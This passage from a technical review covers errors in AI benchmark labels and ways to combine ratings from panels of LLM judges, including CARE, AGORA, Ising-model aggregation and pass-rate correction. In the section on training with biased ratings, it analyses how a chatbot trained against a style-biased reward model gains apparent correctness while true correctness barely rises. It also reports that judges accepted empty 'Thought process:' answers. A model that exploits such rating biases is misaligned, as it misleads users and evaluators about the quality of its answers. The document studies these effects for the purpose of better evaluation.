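The largest changes come from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain English question into a database query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a widely used part of the BIRD benchmark, and in 62.8% of those they could check in another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. In one example, the annotator had swapped longitude and latitude. In others, annotators had taken "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten.

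They then drew 100 examples at random from BIRD, corrected the 48 that contained errors, and ran 16 systems on both versions. Twelve systems improved and four got worse. These are six of the largest changes in rank:

| System | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |

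After the corrections, CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. It gained credit in 12 examples where only the reference query had been wrong, and in 11 of them its original query already matched the corrected one. SFT CodeS-15B had the weakest result, falling from 56% to 52%. In two examples it had made the same mistake as the annotators, counting duplicates it should have left out, and it lost credit once the reference was corrected.

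The rank correlation between the two versions was only 0.32. With 100 examples, one answer is worth a percentage point, so some systems probably changed places by chance. But the small sample explains less than the corrections do, because rankings on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with rankings on all 1,534 examples. Jin and Zhu rewrote 19 of the questions and 17 of the accompanying notes as well as 41 reference queries, so the systems were partly answering different questions. When people corrected only the queries, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking after full correction. An AI program based on OpenAI's o3 also helped to find the errors, which could favour systems that read questions as o3 does, although human experts made the final decisions.

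Corrections to the image benchmark ImageNet-Hard changed models' scores more than their rankings. The benchmark consists of images that an earlier classifier got wrong in all 324 crops the benchmark's builders tried. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared its labels with a new annotation of ImageNet in which people had marked every noticeable object. For 32% of the ImageNet photographs in the benchmark, none of the accepted labels was correct.

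The best classifier's gain from correcting the labels depended on the scoring rule. When Guo kept the old labels and added the newly found objects to the accepted answers, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo accepted only objects that people had found in the picture, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Under the second rule, the classifier gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, because it had named something that was not in the picture. Adding correct answers without removing wrong ones can therefore overstate how much a correction improves a classifier's accuracy.

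The stricter rule left the order of 103 classifiers almost unchanged. About 96% of pairs kept their order (a Kendall's tau of 0.93), and none of the top ten moved more than two places. One probable reason is that the classifiers varied widely in quality, so most pairs were far apart. In the text-to-SQL sample, by contrast, nearly half of the examples were wrong. At that error rate, the earlier inequality holds once the lead on the mislabelled items is slightly larger than the lead on the rest.

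### Why the best systems are often affected most

Under random errors in yes-or-no labels, a system loses e(2p − 1) of its true accuracy. With 10% wrong labels, a system that is right 70% of the time loses 4 points, and one that is right 99% of the time loses 9.8. The best system also has the fewest errors of its own, so wrong labels cause a larger share of its apparent errors. That share is

pe / [pe + (1 − p)(1 − e)].

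| True accuracy | Share with 3% wrong labels | Share with 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7% | 21% |
| 95% | 37% | 68% |
| 99% | 75% | 92% |

The word-sense results show the same pattern. On the 2022 labels, GPT-5.5 had about 400 apparent errors, 190 of which counted as right after the next correction of the labels. ConSeC had about 770 apparent errors, 113 of which counted as right after the same correction, but another 79 of its answers changed from right to wrong.

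Defective questions can also account for only a small share of errors. *KLEAR* (2026), which presents a Korean benchmark, sorted 5,808 wrong answers to three existing benchmarks by cause and traced only 342 (6%) mainly to defective questions, such as those with a wrong reference answer or two identical options. By comparison, 51% of the best classifier's errors on ImageNet-Hard were on images for which no accepted answer was correct.

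The way researchers build hard benchmarks helps explain that difference. When models do well on nearly all items, researchers often keep only the ones the models still get wrong. But a correct answer also counts as an error when the label is wrong. By the new annotation, 11.1% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, compared with 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Keeping only those images would retain about a fifth of the mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

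Selecting images that a classifier got wrong doesn't always raise the share of wrong labels. ImageNet-A also consists of such images, but people then selected the clear ones. One annotator who checked a sample for Guo found 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole.

### An audit that looks for strong models in dissent

If the best models are right about an item and its label is wrong, they should match the label less often than weak models do. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to search seven benchmarks for wrong labels. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, relates the ability of a test taker to the chance of a correct answer. Their version gives a model of ability s the following probability of matching the reference label:

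g + (d − g) / (1 + exp(−a(s − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the probability changes with ability. A very weak model matches the label with probability g, for instance by guessing, and an extremely strong one with probability d. For a well-labelled item, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted every item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, which gives a curve that falls as ability rises. They flagged the item if the falling curve fitted better.

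The method, applied to the answers of 114 models, flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could fit. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels. Among all flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or too subjective for a single answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Flagged items were concentrated in certain tasks. The method flagged fewer than 1% of a set of school mathematics questions, but 32% of a set of difficult comparisons between chatbot answers.

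These percentages rely on GPT-5.4, which used the judgments of several strong models to decide which labels were wrong. If those models share a mistake, the method would flag a correct label. Land and Bikel concede that nobody can tell this case from a wrong label using the answers alone, so they treat flagged items as a list for people to review.

They traced the errors to three main causes. Some benchmarks used mechanical rules, such as marking an answer as better because it met a formatting requirement. Others copied mistakes from older benchmarks. The remaining items had no single best answer, for example because two options were the same.

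### Noisy ratings and correlation

For ratings on a scale, evaluators often report the correlation between a system's scores and the annotators' mean rating. Suppose that K annotators rate each item, the hidden labels have variance σ², and each annotator adds independent noise with variance τ². The noise is unrelated to the system's scores, so their covariance with the mean rating is the same as with the true label. But the variance of the mean rating is σ² + τ²/K instead of σ². The measured correlation is therefore the true correlation multiplied by

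√[σ² / (σ² + τ²/K)].

The fraction under the root is the reliability of the mean rating. With a label variance of 1 and a noise variance of 2, the results are:

| Annotators per item | Reliability | Factor | A true 0.9 becomes | A true 0.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The factor is the same for all systems tested on the same ratings, so it does not change their expected order. Comparisons between studies are less safe because the factor can differ. For example, a system with a true correlation of 0.9 has a measured correlation of 0.52 when one annotator rates each item, while a system with a true correlation of 0.7 has a measured correlation of 0.59 when five annotators rate each item.

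If annotators share part of their error, the ranking of systems can change within a single study too. Suppose 0.5 of each annotator's noise variance of 2 comes from a preference all five share, such as a liking for long answers. A system that reports the true labels exactly now has a measured correlation of 0.75. A system that adds the shared preference to the true labels has a true correlation of 0.82, but its measured correlation is 0.91.

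Unreliable labels also make it hard to tell where a system is weak. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people rate each of about 30,000 possible next turns in a conversation, most of them written by language models. Agreement between the raters was moderate, with a chance-corrected average of 0.33 out of 1. The researchers then compared LLM judges with the raters' most common score:

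| Raters who gave the most common score | Agreement of a yes-or-no judge | Agreement of a judge using a 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that disagreement between people is a valid measure of how difficult an item is, but wrong labels could produce the same figures. By the formula for yes-or-no labels, a judge that is right 93% of the time on every kind of item would score about 0.80 if 15% of the labels were wrong and 0.755 if 20% were. Contested items are probably both harder to judge and less reliably labelled, and some may have no single right answer. Testing a judge only on unanimous items avoids most of the label errors but leaves out about three quarters of this collection, including most of the hard cases.

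### Leakage does not average out

Evaluators often compare two chatbots by their mean scores over many answers. Random noise matters less as the number of answers grows, but leakage does not shrink at all. Say that half of an answer's style leaks into its correctness score, and that the noise has a variance of 2. A new chatbot is exactly as correct as the old one, but its style is 0.4 points better. Its mean correctness score will then be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points higher. With one annotator per answer, the noise alone gives the difference between the two means this standard error:

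| Answers from each chatbot | Standard error | False gain in correctness | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |

The gain would probably not be statistically significant in a small test, but it would be highly significant in a large one. If the new chatbot were 0.1 points less correct than the old one, it would still appear to be 0.1 points more correct.

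### Training on biased ratings

Developers also use ratings to train AI systems. They often train a reward model, a program that learns from people's preferences to predict which answers they will like, and then train a chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If an answer's style affects its ratings, the reward model can learn to reward style as if it were correctness.

The effect on the chatbot depends on which quality is easier to improve. For example, training might be able to reach any improvement c in correctness and s in style for which c² + (s/4)² = 1, which makes style four times as easy to improve. If the ratings measured only correctness, the best result would be c = 1 and s = 0. With a leakage of 0.5, training maximizes c + 0.5s instead, which gives c = 0.45 and s = 3.58. The correctness score rises by 2.24 points, but true correctness rises by only 0.45, less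 than half of the 1 point that was possible. An evaluation by annotators with the same leakage would also show a 2.24-point gain in correctness.

Some reference labels already reflect a preference for long answers. In one item that Land and Bikel examined, a question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer labelled as better says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. They attribute the label to a judge that favoured long answers. They also cite earlier studies in which people and language models gave too little weight to facts and too much to surface features in their preference ratings.

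Land and Bikel found that six reward models did better on comparisons between answers, and worse on factual mathematics questions, than their own average. Training on preferences would explain this if it rewards style more than facts, but the differences were modest and other explanations are possible. Only one of the six, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with wrong labels unusually often. It agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as wrong in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, and it may have seen some of the test items or learned the habits of the people and programs that labelled them. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the training data are not public.

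The word-sense study tests the effect of biased training labels more directly, although the bias concerns dictionary senses, not style. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel all 226,036 examples in the text collection used to train older programs. It disagreed with 21% of the original labels, and the share of labels that were the dictionary's first-listed sense fell from 73.7% to 68.1%. The researchers then retrained three older programs on the new labels, changing nothing else.

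On the original human test labels, which GPT-5.5 had not changed, the three programs improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points. All the gain came from items whose correct sense was not the first in the list. Accuracy on those items rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points across the original and the 2022 test labels, while accuracy on the other items fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points. The programs had apparently learned from the old labels to choose the first sense too often.

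The same three programs improved more, by 5.3 to 6.2 points, when the researchers tested them against the labels corrected in 2022. Errors in the original test labels had therefore hidden about half the benefit of cleaner training data.

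## Do annotator models work for panels of language-model judges?

On most benchmarks so far, annotator models combine the ratings of LLM judges slightly better than a plain average. The gain is large when some judges are nearly useless. But evaluators cannot use the ratings alone to detect an error that all the judges share, so they still need some human labels.

### A good fit, except for the errors

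A panel of LLM judges usually provides many ratings from each of a few annotators, which crowdsourcing seldom does. Every judge can rate every item on every quality, so the table of ratings has no gaps, and collecting the ratings takes little computing time. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used panels of 11 to 20 small language models and collected the ratings for each data set in at most three hours on one graphics processor.

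The judges also differ in skill. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, had 14 language models rate the 1,600 news summaries in the SummEval benchmark. The models' rank correlations with expert ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.57.

Some researchers already use a linear-Gaussian model for such panels. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, study judges that choose between two answers, A and B. If p_km is the probability that judge k assigns to A being better in item m, their model is

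log(p_km / (1 − p_km)) = a_k z_m + b_k + δ_c + κ_kc + η_km.

Each judge has a weight a_k, an offset b_k and a noise variance, as in Jöreskog's model. The new terms describe the effects of changing how the researchers ask, for instance by swapping the order of the answers. δ_c is the effect of change c on the whole panel, and κ_kc is its additional effect on judge k. The fitting procedure estimates the noise variances only at the end, so a judge with little noise gets no extra influence on the other estimates. Ba and colleagues define z_m as the panel's consensus preference and do not equate it with the correct answer.

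That caution is necessary because LLM judges may not make independent errors. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give overlapping training text, similar architectures and reused prompts as reasons judges tend to make errors together. They take these causes from earlier work and do not measure how much each contributes.

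### Five criteria, one impression

LLM judges can score answers on many criteria, but each score may add little information to the others. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

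Leakage may not explain all of this correlation, but whatever its cause, the correlation makes leakage hard to estimate. If two scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.93, the difference between them accounts for only 3.5% of their total variance. That 3.5% contains all the information in the scores about how the two qualities differ, along with noise.

The overall verdicts did not simply follow from the criteria either. Feuer and colleagues predicted each judge's verdict from its five criterion scores and their squares and products. This left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it answered without written reasoning. Each judge gave the five scores and the verdict in one response. Asking about one criterion at a time changed the scores considerably but kept the order of the models under test.

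All four judges were small or older models, and current ones may separate the criteria better. Existing annotator models for LLM panels estimate one quality at a time. Their additional parameters account for shared errors or for how each judge uses the scale, but not for leakage between criteria.

### Separating quality from shared bias

CARE, the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. For Gaussian scores, an entry of zero in this inverse means that two judges' scores are unrelated once we know the scores of all the others. CARE splits the inverse into two parts:

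(covariance of the scores)⁻¹ = S − L.

S is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. Its non-zero off-diagonal entries represent direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. L has low rank, so a few hidden factors account for all of it. One factor is meant to be quality, and the others are confounders, such as a preference for long answers. The algorithm searches for S and L that reproduce the measured inverse, with penalties for non-zero entries in S and for additional factors in L.

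The connection with the ordinary annotator model is close. With one hidden quality and independent noise, the covariance matrix is σ²ffᵀ + T, where f contains the judges' weights and T has their noise variances on its diagonal. Its inverse is

T⁻¹ − c (T⁻¹f)(T⁻¹f)ᵀ, with c = 1 / (1/σ² + Σ_k f_k²/τ_k²).

S is then diagonal and L has a single direction, whose entries are f_k/τ_k². The posterior mean gives the judges these same weights, so in this case CARE reduces to precision weighting.

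With several hidden factors, we have to decide which one is quality. CARE chooses the leading direction of L, which accounts for the most shared variation. Zhao and colleagues reason that quality should affect all the judges, while a confounder is usually weaker or affects only some of them. We cannot confirm this from the scores. As in the rotation problem, many sets of factors produce the same L, so they also have to assume that the factors are independent and that the judges' links to different factors are orthogonal. Orthogonality means that if we multiply each judge's link to quality by the same judge's link to length, the products add up to zero across the judges. If every judge responds positively to both, all the products are positive and the assumption is false.

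Suppose six judges respond equally to quality, which has a variance of 1, and each has a noise variance of 1. Three of them also respond to length, which adds a shared error with a variance of 1. The true L then gives these weights:

| | Total weight of the three length-sensitive judges | Error variance of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 20% | 0.27 |
| Plain mean | 50% | 0.42 |
| Leading direction | 62% | 0.56 |

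The leading direction is a mixture of quality and length, so it gives more weight to the biased judges. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues propose subtracting the remaining directions in proportion to their strength. Here the decomposition does not determine which way the remaining direction points. The correction would reduce the error variance to 0.30 if that direction pointed towards length, but increase it to 1.30 if it pointed the other way.

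Their simulations include a failure of this kind. When most ratings depended only on a confounder, the accuracy of the leading direction fell towards chance as the confounder grew stronger.

The evidence from real data is more favourable. On the four scoring data sets where CARE found more than one factor, the leading factor predicted the reference labels better than any other. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues added two people and two simple programs to a panel of ten language models. The program that rewarded length had a loading of 0.10 on the leading factor and 0.74 on the next one, so CARE separated length from quality as intended. But the two people had loadings of only 0.34 on the leading factor, which was supposed to represent quality, compared with 0.80 for the language model Mistral-7B. People may be noisier raters, or the leading factor may be closer to what small language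 models have in common than to what people value.

### CARE's results

The main comparison used six collections of scored texts. The reference labels came from people, except in UltraFeedback, where they combine scores from GPT-4 and from people. The numbers are mean absolute errors, in points on each collection's scale:

| | What the judges scored | Plain mean | CARE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
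| ASSET | Simplified sentences, 0–100 | 33.66 | 27.63 | 18% |
| FeedbackQA | Answers to questions, 1–5 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 12% |
| Review-5K | Research papers, 1–10 | 2.27 | 1.96 | 14% |
| Summarize | Summaries, 1–7 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 5% |
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot answers, 0–10 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 9% |
| Yelp | Restaurant reviews, 1–5 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 33% |

CARE had the lower error every time. Zhao and colleagues report an average improvement of 17.37%, but they add up the raw errors before calculating the percentage, so ASSET's hundred-point scale dominates the result. The average of the six percentage improvements is about 15%.

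To get these gains, Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of the data, with its reference labels, and used it to choose how strongly to penalize S and L. The plain mean used no labels. Absolute error also includes any general leniency, which they could have estimated from the same labels and subtracted from the mean. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating the confounders.

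On yes-or-no questions and choices between two answers, the Gaussian version did worse than the mean on three of six data sets. Zhao and colleagues also tested a version for hidden variables with two levels, such as good and bad. These are the accuracies:

| | Plain mean | Gaussian CARE | Two-level CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferred answer) | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.564 |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | 0.690 | 0.778 | 0.749 |
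| PKU-BETTER (better answer) | 0.726 | 0.691 | 0.779 |
| PKU-SAFER (safer answer) | 0.717 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| SHP (preferred answer) | 0.634 | 0.543 | 0.695 |
| Summarize (preferred summary) | 0.683 | 0.695 | 0.814 |

The two-level version beat the mean on all six. It divides the judges into three groups with few direct links between them, and uses the average product of three scores, one from each group. Two solutions with the same covariances can differ in these averages, so using them removes the freedom to rotate. This would not help in the Gaussian model, where these averages are all zero because the distribution is symmetric.

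Zhao and colleagues also tested whether judges would accept meaningless answers, such as the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Majority votes accepted between 44% and 67% of these, depending on the text, and two-level CARE accepted between 0% and 50%. But every answer in this test was wrong, so a method that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

### One sensitivity per judge

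AGORA, Ahn's method, leaves shared errors aside and concentrates on the scale. Its hidden quality z_m has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the probability that judge k gives a rating of r or higher is

1 / (1 + exp(−(α_k z_m − β_kr))).

The thresholds β_kr describe how judge k uses the scale, including any severity or reluctance to give extreme ratings. The sensitivity α_k measures how sharply the judge's ratings respond to quality. A judge's weight in the estimate is roughly proportional to α_k². A prior pulls the sensitivity of uninformative judges towards zero and has little effect on the others. EM fits the model without human labels.

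On a five-point scale AGORA needs five parameters per judge, compared with 20 for the model of Dawid and Skene. Ahn tested it with five judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models) on news summaries, 360 responses in conversations and 19,725 translated passages. These are the rank correlations with human scores:

| | SummEval (summaries) | Topical-Chat (conversations) | WMT22 (translations) |
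|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.521 | 0.672 | 0.416 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 0.538 | 0.674 | 0.418 |
| CARE | 0.544 | 0.688 | 0.418 |
| Dawid and Skene | 0.555 | 0.695 | 0.423 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.705 | 0.426 |

AGORA came first on every benchmark, but its lead over Dawid and Skene's much older method was at most 0.010. Dropping the extreme scores, which requires no model, achieved about half of AGORA's gain over the mean on SummEval. CARE ran on its default settings in this comparison, without the labelled data originally used to tune it.

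AGORA's small number of parameters matters more when there are few items. On random samples of 50 summaries, AGORA scored 0.550 on average, while the Dawid-Skene method fell to 0.529, close to the mean's 0.526.

Ahn's main panel was unusually favourable to weighting. In 30 panels of five judges drawn at random from the 14, AGORA's average gain over the mean was at most 0.010, and at most 0.001 on translations. The choice of judges mattered more than the weighting. The best single judge, gemma-4-31B, scored 0.566 on SummEval, more than AGORA did with the main panel, but human labels were needed to identify it. When Ahn used a quarter of the labelled items to choose the five best judges and tested them on the rest, AGORA scored between 0.58 and 0.59, higher than gemma-4-31B on its own.

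As with human annotators, the gain depends on how unequal the judges are. To measure this inequality without labels, Ahn calculates each judge's average correlation with the rest of the panel, then divides the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. If four judges average 0.6 and the fifth averages 0.2, this ratio is 0.31. Across 60 random panels, AGORA's gain over the mean rating rose with this ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.73 on SummEval and 0.61 on Topical-Chat. When Ahn added as many as eight judges that gave random ratings, the mean rating's score on SummEval fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562.

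The same number would be 0.31 if the fifth judge were the only accurate one and the other four shared an error, and AGORA would then give most of the weight to the four inaccurate judges. In Ahn's data, however, the judges who agreed most with each other were mostly the better ones. Across the 14 judges, AGORA's weights had rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.82 with the judges' agreement with people.

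### Judges that vote together

Balasubramanian and colleagues model shared errors in yes-or-no votes directly. Their Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, gives a set of votes J_1, …, J_K, each 0 or 1, a probability proportional to

exp(Σ_k h_k J_k + Σ_{j<k} W_jk J_j J_k).

The number h_k is judge k's own tendency to vote yes, and W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together. The model has one set of these numbers for items whose true label is yes and another for items whose true label is no. If the couplings W_jk are the same in both sets, they cancel, and the best rule is a weighted vote. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges agree.

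With six judges, including two Claude models and DeepSeek-R1, this was considerably more accurate than voting:

| | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Is a summary correct? | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The model needs enough judges because its K(K + 1) + 1 parameters, where K is the number of judges, have to be estimated from 2^K − 1 independent vote frequencies. With four judges there are 21 parameters but only 15 frequencies. With five there are 31 of each, and with six or more there are more frequencies than parameters.

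Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges may not remove shared errors. In their example, every judge is right more often than not. When an item's true label is yes, nearly all the judges vote the same way, usually correctly. If half of the items have this label and the consensus is wrong on a fifth of them, a method that assumes independent errors will get 10% of all items wrong, however many judges it uses. The correct model makes almost no errors, because the judges never agree this closely when the true label is no. If they did, a mistaken consensus would look just like a correct one.

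When the aim is to rank chatbots, unequal judges also affect the error bars. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise contests into a ranking. They let judge k prefer chatbot i to chatbot j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−γ_k(s_i − s_j))),

where s is a chatbot's quality and γ_k is the judge's sensitivity. If chatbot i is one point better, a judge with γ = 2 prefers it 88% of the time and a judge with γ = 0.5 only 62% of the time. The ordinary model has a single sensitivity for everyone. If these two judges each make half of the comparisons, that model estimates a true gap of two points as only 1.6 times as large as a gap of one. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true values less and less often as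 the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around estimates that were still wrong. They also warn that γ_k measures a judge's sensitivity to the ranking that the model has learned, which need not be the correct ranking.

### What human labels add

With human labels for some of the items, we can measure each judge's accuracy instead of inferring it from agreement. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, asks whether we should keep only the best judges. If judge k was right on c of n labelled pairs of answers, Li's method gives the judge's vote a weight of log[(c + 1) / (n − c + 1)]. A judge who was right on 60 of 80 pairs gets 1.07, and one who was right on 20 gets −1.07, so the method reverses that judge's votes. A judge who was right on two of three pairs gets only 0.41, because three labels are weak evidence. Finally, calibration adjusts the combined probabilities to match how often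 they were right on the labelled pairs.

Li tested this on four benchmarks with 38 to 174 judges, using half of each benchmark for calibration. The measure was log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the method gave to the correct answer:

| | Five most accurate judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
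| LLMBar | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Keeping all the judges was better each time. Li argues that even weak judges provide information, because their disagreement shows which items are uncertain. Without calibration, however, removing the weak judges could improve accuracy.

The sizes of these losses are somewhat suspicious. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so about 175 remained for testing. If the method had given the correct answer a probability of 1% on a single pair, that would have added 0.026 to the loss, more than the total in the table. Avoiding even one such error is remarkable on a benchmark of difficult comparisons, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

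### Correcting a pass rate

Evaluators often want only one number, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are acceptable. Suppose a judge passes 75% of 10,000 answers. People also check 300 other answers from the same chatbot, and the judge rates these too:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| People fail | 48 | 72 | 120 |

The judge passes 95% of the good answers (its true-positive rate, TPR) and 40% of the bad ones (its false-positive rate, FPR). If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate should be

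FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ.

Solving 0.40 + 0.55 × θ = 0.75 gives θ = 0.64, so the judge's 75% was 11 points too high. But the correction depends on two error rates that we know only roughly, and dividing by 0.55 magnifies their uncertainty. Its standard error is even larger than that of the 300 human labels alone:

| Method | Pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 75% | 0.4 points |
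| Human labels alone | 60% | 2.8 points |
| Correction for the judge's error rates | 64% | 3.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 62% | 2.4 points |
| Maximum likelihood | 61% | 2.3 points |

Prediction-powered inference measures the judge's average error and subtracts it. On the 300 shared answers, the judge passed 73% and people passed 60%, so the judge's pass rate was 13 points too high. Subtracting 13 points from its overall pass rate of 75% gives 62%. Maximum likelihood estimates θ and both error rates together from all the data. In this example, the judge's 10,000 ratings add as much precision as about 170 more human labels would.

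With few labels, maximum likelihood can produce implausible error rates. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) prevent this by using the labelled answers to calculate a range for each rate that should contain the true value with 75% probability, then searching only within these ranges. In the example, the ranges are about 93–96% for the true-positive rate and 35–45% for the false-positive rate. The maximum-likelihood solution already lies inside both, so the bounds change nothing here, but they matter more with fewer labels.

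This introduces some bias, because at least one of the two ranges will miss the true value about 44% of the time. Shen and colleagues report that the mean squared error was still up to 9% lower than with methods that treat all items alike. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence had an error up to 30% lower than the best alternative.

All these corrections assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled and unlabelled answers. That may be false if the labelled answers come from last year's chatbot. Suppose a new chatbot writes more persuasively, so the judge passes 50% of its bad answers instead of 40%. If the judge passes 75% of the new chatbot's answers overall, the true pass rate is 56%, but correcting with the old error rates would give 64%.

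### Agreement or a few hundred labels

Agreement without labels does say something about which verdicts to trust. Ba and colleagues rank items by risk, using the panel's uncertainty, each judge's departure from what the other judges' responses predict, and the effect of changes in the wording or order of the question. They then compared the panel's majority votes with reference labels:

| | Wrong votes among all items | Wrong votes in the half with the lowest risk |
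|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34% | 20% |
| HaluEval | 19% | 8% |
| MMLU | 23% | 6% |
| LLMBar | 37% | 24% |
| LLMEval² | 21% | 16% |

The ranking was useful, especially on MMLU, a test with objectively correct answers. But on two of the benchmarks, a fifth or more of the votes in the safer half were still wrong. Some of these votes may only appear wrong because the reference labels are faulty, particularly for Chatbot Arena, where the labels are people's preferences.

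Changing the question can reveal a shared bias even without labels. The order of two answers shouldn't matter, so if all the judges change their verdicts when we swap the answers, position affects them all. Zhao and colleagues analysed a similar test, in which adding emojis or decorative formatting to an answer changed the panel's average score by about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. Such tests work only for biases somebody has thought of, and only where we can change one feature of an answer without changing its quality.

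A few hundred trusted labels can show whether the whole panel is too generous, whichever bias causes it. With 300 labels, the standard error of a judge's accuracy is about 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect a serious fault but too large to separate two similar judges. Samples of this size are also too small to separate chatbots with similar pass rates. If two chatbots each have their own 300 labels and a standard error of 2.3 points, their pass rates must differ by more than six points for the difference to exceed twice its standard error.

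The judge's 10,000 ratings per chatbot are far more precise. If the judge's error rates are the same for both chatbots, its ratings rank the two correctly but understate the gap between them. Human labels are then most useful for checking whether the error rates are the same.

### When the trusted labels are noisy

Shen and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth. If the labels contain errors, the correction estimates what the labellers would have said about all the answers. Suppose the true pass rate is 60%, the judge has the same error rates as before and so passes 73% of the answers, and there are enough labels to ignore chance:

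| | Correct labels | 10% random errors | Errors shared with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent true-positive rate | 95% | 91% | 96% |
| Apparent false-positive rate | 40% | 48% | 25% |
| Corrected pass rate | 60% | 58% | 68% |

Random errors make the judge look worse than it is, but they have little effect on the pass rate here because the wrong passes and wrong failures nearly cancel. They matter more for a good chatbot, where a true pass rate of 90% would give a corrected rate of 82%.

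Having several people label each answer reduces random errors. If three people each make independent mistakes on 10% of the answers, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. With a budget of 300 labels, we could have three people check the same 100 answers instead of one person checking 300. For a chatbot with a true pass rate of 90%, this would reduce the typical error of the human estimate from about 8 percentage points to 4. At a true pass rate of 60%, checking 300 answers once is better because there is little bias to remove.

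In the last column of the table, people wrongly pass a fifth of the bad answers, and the judge passes all of those too. These answers might confidently state a false date that both the people and the judge missed. The shared errors make the judge look better than it is and the corrected pass rate eight points too high. More labels from the same people would only make this wrong figure more precise, and a majority vote would not help if they all miss the same mistakes. Finding the error takes a check that doesn't depend on the impressions of the people or the judge, such as looking up the date or running the code in an answer.
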